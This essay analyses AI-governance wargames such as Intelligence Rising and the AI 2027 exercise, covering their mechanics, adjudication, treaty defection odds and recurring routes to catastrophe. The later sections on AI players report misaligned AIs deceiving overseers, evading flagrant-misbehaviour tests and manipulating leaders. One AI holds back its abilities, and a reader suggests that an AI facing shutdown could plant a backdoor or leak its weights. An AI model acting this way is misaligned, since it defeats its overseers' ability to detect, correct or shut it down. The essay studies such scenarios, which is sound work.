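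The US team thinks its law is nearly certain to pass. Its five dice would give it an 87% chance if nobody opposed it, and Alphabet's chief executive said during the negotiation that the company welcomed the law. Alphabet's secret lobbying lowers the chance to 45%. The United States rolls 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, for two successes. Alphabet rolls 6, 5, 3 and 1, also for two, and the law fails because a tie isn't enough. The facilitator announces that the bill has stalled in the Senate but doesn't tell the other teams about the lobbying.

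China rolls five dice against Alphabet's three to steal the General Language Model, which gives it a 55% chance. China gets three successes to Alphabet's one, so it now has the model. The facilitator tells China privately and tells Alphabet nothing. If the US had used its secret action to lend Alphabet two dice of cyber defence, China's chance would have fallen to 37%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams do pool their defences like this and that attackers sometimes succeed anyway.

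Among the remaining actions, China and Alphabet each gain a unit of talent. Tencent rolls four dice and gets no 5 or 6, which happens about one time in five, so it hires nobody. Both security programmes work, raising the cyber power of the United States to 5 and of Tencent to 4. Alphabet launches Prompt Continuation and gains a point of budget, and Tencent builds its agent. Of the three small safety projects, only the American one succeeds.

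Cheap text from Alphabet's new product then floods the election campaign. The labelling law would have dealt with that concern, but it failed, so stability drops to 6. The theft doesn't reduce stability because nobody has noticed it.

The facilitator resolves the election last. The facilitator had planned to keep the president in office on a roll of 3 or more, but decides that voters are angry about the fake messages and raises the target to 4. The die shows 3, so the president loses, but would have won with the original target.

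No team has a three-point lead in anything, so the game continues. The US players now have a new president to portray and believe that the Senate blocked their law. The Alphabet players believe their research is safe. Both teams will plan the next two years based on those beliefs, and neither will learn the truth before the debrief unless another player reveals it or the facilitator accidentally gives it away.

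The turn took 15 rolls. If the facilitator spends a minute on each, including explaining what it means, the rolls take up half the round. This is a strong practical reason to limit teams to two actions.

### The AI 2027 exercise

Rounds in the AI 2027 exercise are just as long, but each covers only one to three months of the story, according to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. In a four-hour session with time for a briefing and a debrief, six turns would cover six to eighteen months, compared with twelve years for six turns of Intelligence Rising.

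The length of a turn affects what a government can usefully attempt. In Intelligence Rising, a president can propose a law, pass it and see its effects before the next turn. In the AI 2027 exercise, a law that takes a year arrives several turns too late, so players will tend to look for actions a government can take within a week, such as seizing a data centre. Players who rely on emergency powers in this exercise may be responding only to the length of a turn.

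The exercise opens in the middle of an AI race. In the version on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the scenario begins in April 2027, earlier than in the Montréal version. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and is running its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides. The organisers start here because they see it as the last point in their forecast that is anywhere close to robust. They doubt that governments will intervene in a big way before then, but think major governments will consider extreme moves afterwards.

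The organisers recommend 8 to 14 players. In Montréal the roles are the US government, the leading company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The player representing the press and public can hear the company's explanation, decide it is nonsense and start a protest, whereas Intelligence Rising handles public anger mostly through the stability score and the election roll.

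The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions. Reality rolls dice only when an outcome is genuinely uncertain, so the facilitator's judgement determines much of what scores and dice determine in Intelligence Rising.

The other big difference is the AI. In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays it, and nobody knows whether it is safe until the last dice roll. Adler, in contrast, played the AI and knew its values from the start, because the opening roll had set them. His character grew more capable every round, including at training even more powerful AI systems.

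The AI in such a game has definite goals, which one player knows and can lie about, so the safety team has something to discover. The other players can question the AI, set traps for it or notice that following its advice keeps giving it more computing power. This makes the exercise a good way to think about deception and about what evidence would convince a president to shut a system down. Intelligence Rising is better suited to exploring whether teams will spend resources on safety research while the danger is still uncertain.

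Having a person play the AI makes the facilitator's job harder. Suppose Adler's character tries to persuade an engineer to give it access to a server. The player's argument may be poor, but the character is supposed to be far more persuasive than any person, so the facilitator has to guess how well a much better argument would have worked, without having seen persuasion at that level. A generous guess can let the AI take over the world in two turns, while a strict one makes a superintelligence about as dangerous as a clever person.

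### How a rule can produce a finding

In Intelligence Rising, the final safety roll comes from the designers, and its arithmetic can look like a discovery about AI. Take some illustrative figures. Suppose every team that deploys has a 0.8 chance of passing its own safety roll, the rolls are independent, and one failure means catastrophe. Then the chance that all of them pass is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each team:

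- one team: 0.8, or 80%
- two teams: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%
- three teams: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%

An organiser who ran a hundred games with two deploying teams and a hundred with three would expect about 36 catastrophes in the first set and 49 in the second. This increase of about a third comes entirely from multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.8 once more for the third team. It would appear even if nobody in the three-team games behaved any worse, so it isn't evidence that a third competitor makes catastrophe that much more likely.

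The rule makes some sense, because if several developers release powerful systems, there are more chances for one to go wrong. Its weakness is that it assumes the rolls are independent. Teams that use the same safety methods, published or stolen, may share the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either every system is safe or none is, a single roll would decide the outcome and the figure would stay at 80% however many teams deployed.

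Reality might lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw common to all the systems, and each team's separate risk is set so that a team on its own still passes 80% of the time. Two teams then both pass in 71% of games, and three all pass in 63%. Adding a third team still lowers the chance that every team passes, but by eight percentage points instead of thirteen. Additional teams could be much less of a problem if the first safe system can protect the world from the unsafe ones.

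The players decide how many teams deploy and how much safety work they do first. If waiting a turn would raise each team's chance of success from 80% to 90%, two teams that both wait have an 81% chance of a good ending, and two that both hurry have 64%. The roll that follows adds drama but no information about AI. The decision to wait or hurry is worth studying, so an organiser should record who chose to deploy, what odds they believed they faced and what reason they gave.

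The slides tell teams to assign all their talent every turn, either to basic technologies or to products and capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe companies putting researchers on safety projects, so a team can change direction, but it has no simple way to leave researchers idle. If players keep pushing research forward in game after game, some of that persistence comes from this instruction. A designer curious about whether players would hold back could add a "no research this turn" box to the form and see whether anyone uses it.

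### Four ways to decide an outcome

If the US government tries to nationalise Alphabet in the game, the facilitator could decide the result by free judgement, a fixed rule, dice or structured argument, and each method has a drawback.

*Free judgement* means that the facilitator decides what happens, for example that Congress refuses. It takes perhaps thirty seconds, works for any action a player can invent, and can account for details no rulebook would cover, such as a promise the president made last turn. But the players have to trust the facilitator's knowledge of a very broad subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that ruling on actions in real time can be challenging when a game ranges over speculative AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. The three facilitators behind their study have doctorates in the philosophy of science, computer science and information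 systems. They know far more about AI than most people who might run such a game, but they may also have to rule on events outside their fields, such as a naval blockade of Taiwan.

A *fixed rule* might let a government nationalise a company if its soft power is at least two points higher than the company's. Applying a rule is as quick as using judgement, and fairer because everybody can read it beforehand and plan around it. Fixed rules also make games easier to compare. However, they only cover actions the designer foresaw. Players also learn to aim for the threshold, so the US team may spend six years collecting soft power just to reach it, which no real government would do. Like a spoken ruling, the rule depends on somebody's opinion about American politics, but the designer formed that opinion before the game.

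*Dice* are a reasonable way to settle real uncertainty, and players generally accept bad luck more easily than a bad ruling, but someone still has to set the odds. In Intelligence Rising, an American attempt to nationalise a company needs extra checks, which might stand for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. If the attempt has to pass one check at 60% and another at 50%, it succeeds 30% of the time, and a third check at 50% lowers that to 15%. A facilitator can therefore make an action almost impossible by adding checks, even if each roll looks fair.

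Those checks also affect what people conclude from the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a recurring trend that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. That may well be true of the real countries, but in the games it partly reflects how hard the facilitators made nationalisation for the American team.

*Structured argument* is the basis of what wargamers call a matrix game. Usually, a player states an action and gives reasons why it should work, the others give reasons why it shouldn't, and the facilitator sets odds based on the balance of the arguments and rolls dice. More formal versions use a matrix to score an action by the resources behind it. The main advantage is that the ruling draws on the whole group's knowledge. For example, a player may point out that the president needs less help from Congress than the facilitator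 thought, because the US Defense Production Act can let federal agencies take control of a company's operations when national security depends on them.

Deciding outcomes by argument is slow: eight actions at four minutes each take 32 minutes, longer than a whole round of Intelligence Rising. It also favors people who speak confidently. And it doesn't work for secret moves, because nobody can argue against a cyberattack they haven't heard of. If players debate the public actions and the facilitator rules alone on the secret ones, players can avoid objections by acting in secret.

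Contrary Research has tried using an AI game master. In its game, five teams talk openly, split up for private deals and then each submit one to three secret actions on a device. The AI processes all the actions together, updates the state of the world, narrates the result and sends each team private feedback. It is a language model, and it still decides outcomes by free judgement. This saves time and makes it easy to handle many secret actions at once. However, players can't see what the model's assumptions about geopolitics are based on, and a fluent story may discourage them from asking.

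When a model generates the outcomes, the organiser can submit the same set of actions twenty times in the middle of a game and see how much the results differ, which no human facilitator could do. If China's attack starts a war in nineteen of the runs, the model consistently predicts that such attacks lead to war, and the organiser can decide whether they agree. If the outcomes vary widely, players shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the one they got.

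For a game with human facilitators, a mixture of methods usually works best. Fixed rules suit anything that happens every turn, such as research. Facilitators can use their judgement for actions that would obviously succeed or fail, and roll dice for the doubtful ones. Argument is best saved for one public action a turn, the one that could change the whole game. Larger games can also have a white cell, whose members only adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend this where a game needs objectivity or where players might doubt the facilitator, even silently. Small games seldom have enough people for this. *AGI development role-playing game* calls for one to three game makers for 8 to 20 players. With 20 players, having a second game maker would help considerably, since one can prepare rulings while the other answers questions.

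### In the room or online

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw no direct effect of playing online rather than in person on how the stories came out, though they did not set out to measure one. Playing online does make the facilitator's job considerably harder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it easier to keep track of the state of the world in person. Online, players spread out over many video calls and private messages at once, and the facilitator has to piece together what they agreed.

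Players in the same room also learn from watching each other. If the Chinese and American presidents spend ten minutes whispering in a corner, everyone sees it and the companies start to worry. Online, the other teams don't see that conversation. An organiser who wants to study secret diplomacy may prefer to play online, but suspicion spreads more naturally in person.

The rules can also limit how players move around the room. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour megagame in December 2024, with thirty players in five teams plus an environmental activist and a journalist. The university's *Age of Intelligence* describes how the game master announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic worldwide, after which teams could no longer send representatives across the room. Players felt that loss at once, and probably more sharply than they would have felt a one-point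 fall in a stability score. The game had nine rounds, so each could last at most twenty minutes, including the game master's explanations.

For most organisers, the best arrangement is probably to have players talk in person and submit their actions in writing. Players of Intelligence Rising already use laptops or phones in the room to reach the game's materials, and a shared form is free. Written actions stop players from changing their plans once they hear what a rival has done. They also leave a record of what each team intended, which players are unlikely to remember accurately three hours later.

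### Signs that a facilitator is steering

Every facilitator influences the game, and most of that influence is harmless. It becomes steering when the facilitator's wish for a particular ending starts to affect the rulings. Facilitators may not notice that they are steering, so it helps to know how it looks to others.

Unequal odds are the easiest sign to check. In the worked turn, Alphabet and Tencent both tried to recruit researchers. If Alphabet needed one success and Tencent two, the facilitator should have a reason before the roll and be able to explain it. Odds that change after a player describes the consequences of success are more suspicious, because the facilitator may be basing them on whether those consequences are welcome.

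The timing of outside events can also bias the game. A startup could realistically make a breakthrough just after the four teams agree to stop research, but if this happens every time they agree, the facilitator is teaching them that stopping is impossible. The opposite habit is to rescue players from their failures, for example by letting a failed hack turn up something useful or having a botched deployment cause a small accident that everybody learns from. A facilitator who would accept only one of the two possible results of a roll shouldn't roll. It is more honest to announce the outcome as a judgement and let people object.

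Private conversations are harder to control. A player playing China might ask how the world would react to a strike on a data centre, and the facilitator might reply that most governments would understand. The player will take this as permission, because the facilitator decides how the world reacts, whereas in real life it would be one adviser's opinion. It is safer for the facilitator to describe what the character's staff would know, including what they disagree about.

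The offer to delay deployment is also a nudge, in this case towards caution. This is defensible because a player caught up in the race may not realise that waiting is allowed. The facilitator should make the offer to every deploying team in the same words so that the teams' answers can be compared.

Players' behavior also shows when the facilitator is steering too much. They stop asking each other for support and start asking the facilitator what would be allowed. Their proposed actions become longer and more carefully worded. A player who proposed bold moves in the first two turns goes quiet after the third refusal.

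These remedies take little work. The facilitator can write down the target number before rolling, keep a list of rulings with brief reasons, and ask a colleague to check the list during the break for similar actions that were treated differently. Avin and colleagues invite players to record any disagreement with how actions were resolved in the debrief, and regard their comments as a crucial check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It is best to collect these objections in writing before the facilitator explains anything, because players tend to stop arguing once they hear a good explanation from the person who knows all the secrets.

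## How catastrophe comes about when rival teams play

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to record the endings that the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising had learned to recognise over the 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. They describe their study as the first to report results from using games to anticipate the future of AI. It relies largely on the facilitators' memories.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. The form covered what had happened early, midway, late and at the end, and how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed it for 17 of the 43 games, and for about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. The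 three facilitators then independently answered the same questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies. Saeri then led a session in which they pooled their answers and grouped them on an online whiteboard.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups: seven for university courses, seven for think tanks or NGOs, six for student groups, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurers and three for others, with no separate category for governments.

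The paper describes its findings with phrases like "most games" and "quite a few games", and gives hardly any counts. The forms could have provided a rough tally of the eleven themes for 17 games, but the paper doesn't include one. The facilitators also designed the game. Their study is therefore much better evidence that a chain of events can arise in play than of how often it does.

### Races, thefts and attacks

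When teams do their research openly, a race almost always develops between the technology companies. Breakthroughs attract researchers and researchers produce more breakthroughs, so company players use their actions for hiring and poaching. For example, Alphabet opens laboratories in Europe and Africa, while Tencent recruits through its popular video games. Safety research helps a company less in the race, and it protects the other teams as much as the one that does it.

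The companies try to get somebody else to pay for safety work. Their players spend a fair amount of time telling both governments, including the rival one, how important safety is, while most of their researchers work on the next basic breakthrough. Once radically transformative AI is within reach, the companies hastily move people to the safety technologies still missing, urge the other teams to do the same and prepare to deploy. By then, they have little time to recover if a safety project fails.

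Governments could slow the companies down, but in most games they join the race by funding a company, buying its services or partnering with it. In a large minority of games, the two states race each other directly, which often requires nationalising a company. In quite a few games, American companies agree to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. A government that relies on a company for weapons presumably becomes less willing to restrain it.

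The leader in such a race can suddenly lose its advantage to theft. The facilitators list the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in all the games, and the victims often suspected nothing until late in the game. Surprisingly often, one side leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Tencent is secretly working on radically transformative AI when the US government attacks the project with Microsoft's help. If a theft succeeds while the facilitator is resolving the final turn, the leader has a rival that can also deploy. The two sides may fight or negotiate, or neither may react in time and both deploy.

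Theft can affect safety as well as who wins. A company that is two years ahead could spend that time on safety, but not once a rival has caught up. The thief may also have the capability without the safety work that goes with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons why safety research may not spread. Its owners may keep it private because it would reveal how their system works, and others may lack the skill to apply it or the time to adapt it to a different system. A stolen model could therefore be more dangerous when the thief uses it than when its developer does, even if both have good intentions.

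In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks to stop the leader from developing advanced AI. The attacker is usually a government and its technology company acting together. For example, China learns from published research or spying that Alphabet is close, and launches a cyber operation with Tencent to halt the work or get into a position to steal it. Attackers fear that the first side to deploy will gain a permanent advantage. Without a treaty that protects other states' autonomy, a government can see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence.

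Good safety work doesn't remove this fear. The facilitators often saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its own values. Poor safety work can also provoke an attack, usually when two American companies are racing each other and neglecting safety, and China decides to intervene.

In an online game that Gruetzemacher ran with players who had met through an AI safety programme, such an attack escalated to the use of nuclear weapons, although no one lost control of an AI. The teams had agreed to stop most capabilities research, but Alphabet openly broke the agreement and began working on AGI. The person playing China had originally considered only anonymous cyberattacks, but Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China then attacked Alphabet's servers and its headquarters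 in Mountain View. The attack left Alphabet with only one unit of talent, and it failed its roll for AGI. The American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China's coalition still gained a decisive advantage because its cyber power was spread across many places, and the United States ended the game close to collapse.

Players used nuclear weapons in only a few of the 43 games, but the facilitators say that military conflict never improves an ending, because it destroys data centres and safety research, leaves fewer researchers and gives whoever is left a strong incentive to deploy AI in a hurry. The facilitators have become much more worried about a war over AI since they started running the games.

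In around a third of the most recent games, China invades Taiwan and takes over the factories of the chip manufacturer TSMC, mainly for computing power. This sets Western companies back significantly. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that disrupting the supply of chips tends to slow AI progress rather than stop it, and that Taiwan often comes up in a game without deciding how it ends.

### Several systems at once, in an unstable world

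More than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. This typically happens just after a breakthrough becomes public, either because a company published it or because the facilitator announced that an outside laboratory had made it. Several companies then assign their researchers to the last step at the same time. Each system gets its own safety roll, so each additional system makes a good ending less likely.

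The rules set those odds, but the players determine how many teams arrive together. Publishing research helps several teams arrive at once because everyone can build on it. Keeping research secret doesn't reliably prevent this, because other teams can steal it.

Slow policy causes damage more gradually. A company releases a product that causes some harm, then releases the next one while the government is dealing with that harm. In most games, companies progress faster than governments can plan. Some government players are still focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while the companies are automating large numbers of jobs or pursuing radically transformative AI.

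In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, global stability starts at 7 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that rate, it would reach zero around the sixth or seventh turn. Games last four to six turns, so gradual decline alone would end few of them. The decline probably matters more because it leaves the world vulnerable to other shocks, such as a naval blockade or the discovery of a major theft, which it can survive at 7 but may not survive at 2.

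The cycle comes from the game's design, but players mostly failed to adapt to it, even after several repetitions. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. The US team could also use all its actions before an election to keep its party in power. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, existing agreements usually suffered. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is generally very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

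### Why nobody waits at the end

No team in these games chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues highlight this because the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent much of the game telling others how important it was.

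Yet the same study reports that pausing development *before* AGI or comprehensive AI services frequently led to better outcomes. The two findings are compatible because teams face different situations early and late in the game. During an early pause, no team has a system ready to deploy, other teams can join the pause, and there is still time for safety research and for teams to check on each other. Near the end of the game, one team has a system ready, a rival may be equally close, and little time remains.

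The earlier pauses also affect which teams face the final choice. A team that paused and finished its safety research has less reason to delay deployment, and some teams that paused may never have reached deployment. Teams that reach it with safety work unfinished are more likely to have hurried throughout the game, so their refusal to wait is weak evidence of what more cautious teams would have done in their place.

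A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why waiting is unattractive. Suppose that a team's system has an 80% chance of being safe now and a 90% chance if the team waits one turn. If a rival deploys during that turn, the rival's system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the game ends there. Score a safe victory for the team as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Let *v* be the value the team places on a safe victory for its rival, and *r* the chance that the rival deploys first. Then:

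- deploying now is worth 0.8
- waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8 × *v* × *r*

Waiting is better when *r* is less than 0.1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8*v*). If the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, *v* is 0, and the team should wait only if the rival has less than an 11% chance of deploying first. If *v* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 20%. If the team would be equally happy with either side's safe victory, *v* is 1, and waiting is better unless the rival is certain to deploy first.

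Players' reluctance to wait may therefore depend as much on how they feel about losing as on how they judge the danger. The rules of Intelligence Rising encourage a low *v*, because one team can win or everyone can lose, but the teams can't win together. In the online game with the nuclear strike, an American player supported Alphabet's attempt at AGI partly because it seemed better than letting China win. Afterwards, he regretted not realising sooner that another team winning was better than everyone losing, and wished for a version with a shared victory.

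Real governments may also place a low value on a rival's victory, so the behaviour isn't necessarily an artefact of the rules. An organiser could test this by asking the deploying team to write down its estimates of *v* and *r* before it decides, or by adding a shared victory to half the games.

The same online game includes a near-exception. After gaining its decisive advantage, China decided to develop comprehensive AI services and spend years validating the safety procedures before full deployment. The final roll, on a ten-sided die, came out safe. Whether or not this counts as a delay, it fits the calculation, because China no longer had a rival that could deploy first.

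The paper also doesn't report how many teams faced the choice. If 20 teams had decided independently and none had delayed, the true rate of delay among such teams could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 teams, the limit would be about 7%. The finding is good evidence that delay was rare among these players under these rules, but a rare decision to delay could matter a great deal if the head of the leading company made it.

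### What went with better endings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the most emphasis on coordination between states. Players shared research findings, worked together on safety or agreed on regulation that applied to everyone. Teams had the best chance of success when they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years of game time and signed agreements with rigorous verification. Treaties drafted in the final minutes usually failed.

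Nationalisation could help too, especially alongside international agreements, because it reduced the number of separate parties that had to agree on how much to spend on safety. The Chinese team found it easier to nationalise, partly because the facilitators made the American team pass extra checks. But few games had both nationalisation and international cooperation, and deception could still break the agreements.

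In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, though sometimes only from midway through. The facilitators acknowledge that this may reflect the players' own beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. These teams often helped steer the game towards safer deployment, but many games that had one still ended badly.

The facilitators also came to believe that a good ending often requires an agreement to let states with opposing systems of government keep their autonomy. Such an agreement raises *v* in the calculation above, because losing the race no longer means losing everything. It also gives the side that is behind less reason to attack. Over the years, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially with such an agreement in place. But the winner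 could break its promise once nobody can enforce it.

None of this shows how much each of these choices helped. Players who pause early are probably also more likely to trust each other and invest in safety, and no organiser assigned pauses to some games and not others. The facilitators say such caution is perhaps less realistic. Even in the best games, the ending usually still depended on a dice roll.

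### When somebody plays the AI

In the AI 2027 exercise, the AI can cause trouble throughout the game, not only at the last roll. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to war game AI superintelligence scenarios* (2025), Adler played the AI in a five-hour session with 11 other players. The opening dice roll made his AI misaligned before any human player made a decision, but the humans could still affect how much power it got and whether they noticed the misalignment.

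In one variant of the exercise, the US administration was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another variant, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, the other players acted as they would normally expect their characters to, and the AIs won easily.

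Someone who took part in both games attributes the difference mainly to leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. When the Americans proposed the pause, China couldn't persuade Brazil to support a counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of an AI takeover. It also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organisers thinks China could have played more aggressively and would like to try the scenario again.

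These results agree with the finding from Intelligence Rising that early pauses help, and suggest that it also matters which country wants the pause. However, there was only one game of each kind, and in the first the organisers wrote the scenario so that the president wanted to pause. That game shows that a pause led by the United States can work under this facilitator's assumptions, but it is not evidence of whether a real president would lead one.

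"Optimal China" also had a route to catastrophe that can't occur in Intelligence Rising. The AI sought power but had some ethical constraints. The American companies' safety tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided, so they missed the problem. As the AIs improved, everyone of strategic importance needed AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals. People under an AI's influence could also rewrite the official specification of how it should behave, so an AI that had followed its instructions could then become dangerous without disobeying them.

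How easily this works depends on how persuasive the facilitator allows the AI to be, and the player who reported it doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. The failed tests depend less on the AI's persuasiveness, and they show a specific weakness that a company could check for in its own testing.

Other games run by the same organisers had stranger results. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build much more intelligent successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. The AIs faced the alignment problem themselves, which prevented the runaway growth that the humans feared. Players tell a story about another game in which an aligned AI openly said it was holding back its abilities. The Western players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. Afterwards, the person playing the AI explained that it had been trying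 to ensure a smooth transition.

Some plausible routes to catastrophe never came up. A reader of the AI 2027 scenario suggested to the organisers that an AI facing shutdown could plant a backdoor in its company's network or let a competitor steal its weights. One organiser replied that nobody had yet tried this in their games, and that the players may have lacked imagination.

### What recurs across the designs

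The table compares the two games by whether each route to catastrophe arises during play or is part of the design.

| Route to catastrophe | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race and neglect safety | A race almost always develops when research is public | The race is under way when play begins |
| Theft erases a lead | Among the most common events in play | China has already stolen the leading model |
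| One side attacks the other's AI programme or data centres | In quite a few games | In at least one game, missile strikes destroyed data centres |
| Several teams deploy and one system is unsafe | Often, with a separate safety roll for each team | No separate safety rolls; AIs can have different goals |
| Slow policy reduces stability | Nearly always, through the stability score | No such score, and turns too short for most laws |
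| AIs manipulate the people in charge | Can't arise, since nobody plays the AI | In at least one game |

Attacks are the only route to catastrophe that arises from players' choices in both games. In the AI 2027 exercise, the missile strikes in "Optimal China" destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its chip production equalled a larger share of the computing power that was left. Destroying data centres may therefore give states more reason to fight over the factories that make replacement chips. In Intelligence Rising, Taiwan tends to matter earlier, as a way to slow a rival.

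Races and thefts also appear in both games, but their appearance in the AI 2027 exercise doesn't show that they arise naturally, because its designers put them in the opening scenario. An organiser could test this by starting that exercise a year earlier, with the model still secure and the companies roughly level, and seeing whether the players end up in the same situation.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that looks more closely at states, and at how their leaders make decisions under economic, military and cultural pressures as they develop AGI and integrate it into their societies. Intelligence Rising usually ends when somebody deploys the most advanced AI, whereas Tsunami also covers what governments do with AGI as it spreads, so it is a better place to look for conflicts over jobs, military power or culture that begin after a successful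 deployment. RAND's summary gives the game's purpose and the kinds of lessons it produced but not how any session ended, so Tsunami isn't yet evidence for or against any route in the table.

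## Negotiating against the clock

A treaty that players draft in the last minutes of Intelligence Rising usually fails. The failure may reflect how rivals bargain when the most advanced AI is close to being built, or only that ten minutes is too short to write a treaty. To tell which, an organiser has to separate three sources of time pressure. The *story deadline* is the date by which the characters have to decide. *Playing time* is the number of minutes the players get. The *pace of AI* is how much more capable the systems become each turn.

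In Berlin, Martin and colleagues gave players 30 minutes to act out a five-day summit at the White House, while their characters had two weeks before training starts. If the summit's talks ran for eight hours a day, each minute of play would represent 80 minutes of talks. The AI doesn't change during the game, so its progress puts nobody under pressure.

In Intelligence Rising, two years pass in every turn, so a treaty about this turn's systems may be out of date by the next. The Chinese players in the "Optimal China" game had only months of story time before superintelligence, however long they talked. Another half hour of play would relieve a shortage of playing time but wouldn't help with either of these problems.

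### The closing minutes

Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw races end in negotiations between the United States and China more often when players portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically. Those talks usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both sides. When the teams signed a hurried agreement, one of them often broke it, and a cyberattack or military conflict followed before the game ended. Treaties that players had prepared over several turns did better.

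Lack of time partly explains why teams fail to agree. Four teams make six possible pairs, and only two pairs can talk at once. If 12 minutes of a 30-minute round are left for talking, each pair gets four minutes. In that time, the players would have to agree on which research to stop, who inspects whom and what happens to anyone who cheats. Real governments would have two years and a large staff, so a failure to agree in the game is weak evidence about what they could manage.

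Lack of time explains the broken treaties less well, since the players had managed to sign them. One problem is that the people who sign may not control the AI. In these games, American governments often partner with AI companies, which tend to keep the final say over deployment. These companies also act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues to advance them.

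Players also tend to start too late. They usually showed no awareness that the policies they chose on the way to radically transformative AI would shape the conditions in which they later had to govern it. For example, a US team that spends its first three turns provoking China makes the final negotiation harder.

### The secret defection check

Intelligence Rising has an optional rule for finding out whether teams keep their agreements. It works like this:

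1. The teams agree on an AI treaty, usually led by the United States and China and supported by the companies.
2. The facilitator considers how much effort went into verifying it.
3. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder it is.

An organiser who borrows this check also needs a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeds and whether the others notice it. For example, a defecting team could roll one die for each unit of talent it hides, while the inspectors roll one die for each action the parties used for verification.

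Only a few of the 43 games had an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI. In those games, there was usually at least one defection, by a team with a lot of research capacity. This makes the players sound treacherous, but a treaty with several parties can fail often even if each of them is fairly reliable. Suppose each of four parties keeps its word with probability 0.85, independently of the others. Then the chance that they all do is:

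0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

So at least one party defects in 48% of cases. If each party's reliability drops slightly, to 0.84, the figure rises to about half. "Usually at least one defection" is therefore compatible with each player keeping their word more than four times out of five.

The four parties' decisions are poorly modeled as independent. If the Chinese government and its technology company always act together, there are only three decisions, and the chance that everyone complies rises to 61%. But suspicion can lower that chance. Each party faces a 39% chance that at least one of the other three will cheat, and if that worry lowers each party's own chance of complying to 70%, all four comply only 24% of the time.

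The check may also give players the idea of cheating, because the facilitator privately offers breaking the treaty as one of two options and describes how hard it would be. An organiser could compare these games with ones in which nobody asks, and a team that wants to cheat has to think of it and spend a secret action on it.

### What verification changes

Inspectors can discourage a party from cheating and catch one that tries. The table uses invented figures for a treaty with four parties, again assuming that each decides independently.

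| Verification | Chance that each party tries to cheat | Share of attempts that inspectors stop | Chance that nobody cheats successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 52% |
| Catches cheats but deters nobody | 15% | 60% | 78% |
| Deters cheats but catches nobody | 5% | 0% | 81% |
| Deters and catches | 5% | 60% | 92% |

Deterrence depends on what happens to a cheat who gets caught. Let *G* be what a team gains by cheating successfully and *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it. On average, a team benefits from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch half of all attempts. If the gain is three times the loss, they need to catch three quarters.

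On the last turn, *L* can be close to zero because the other teams have no turns left to punish anyone. The formula then gives a threshold of nearly 100%, so no realistic inspection would deter a team that wanted to cheat. A treaty signed in the second of six turns leaves four more turns for inspecting and punishing, which is probably a large part of why early treaties do better. Extra minutes in the final round wouldn't give teams another turn to punish cheating.

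Players who know which turn is the last have a reason to cheat on that turn, and players who expect this have a reason to cheat one turn earlier. An organiser can weaken this reasoning by not announcing the number of turns.

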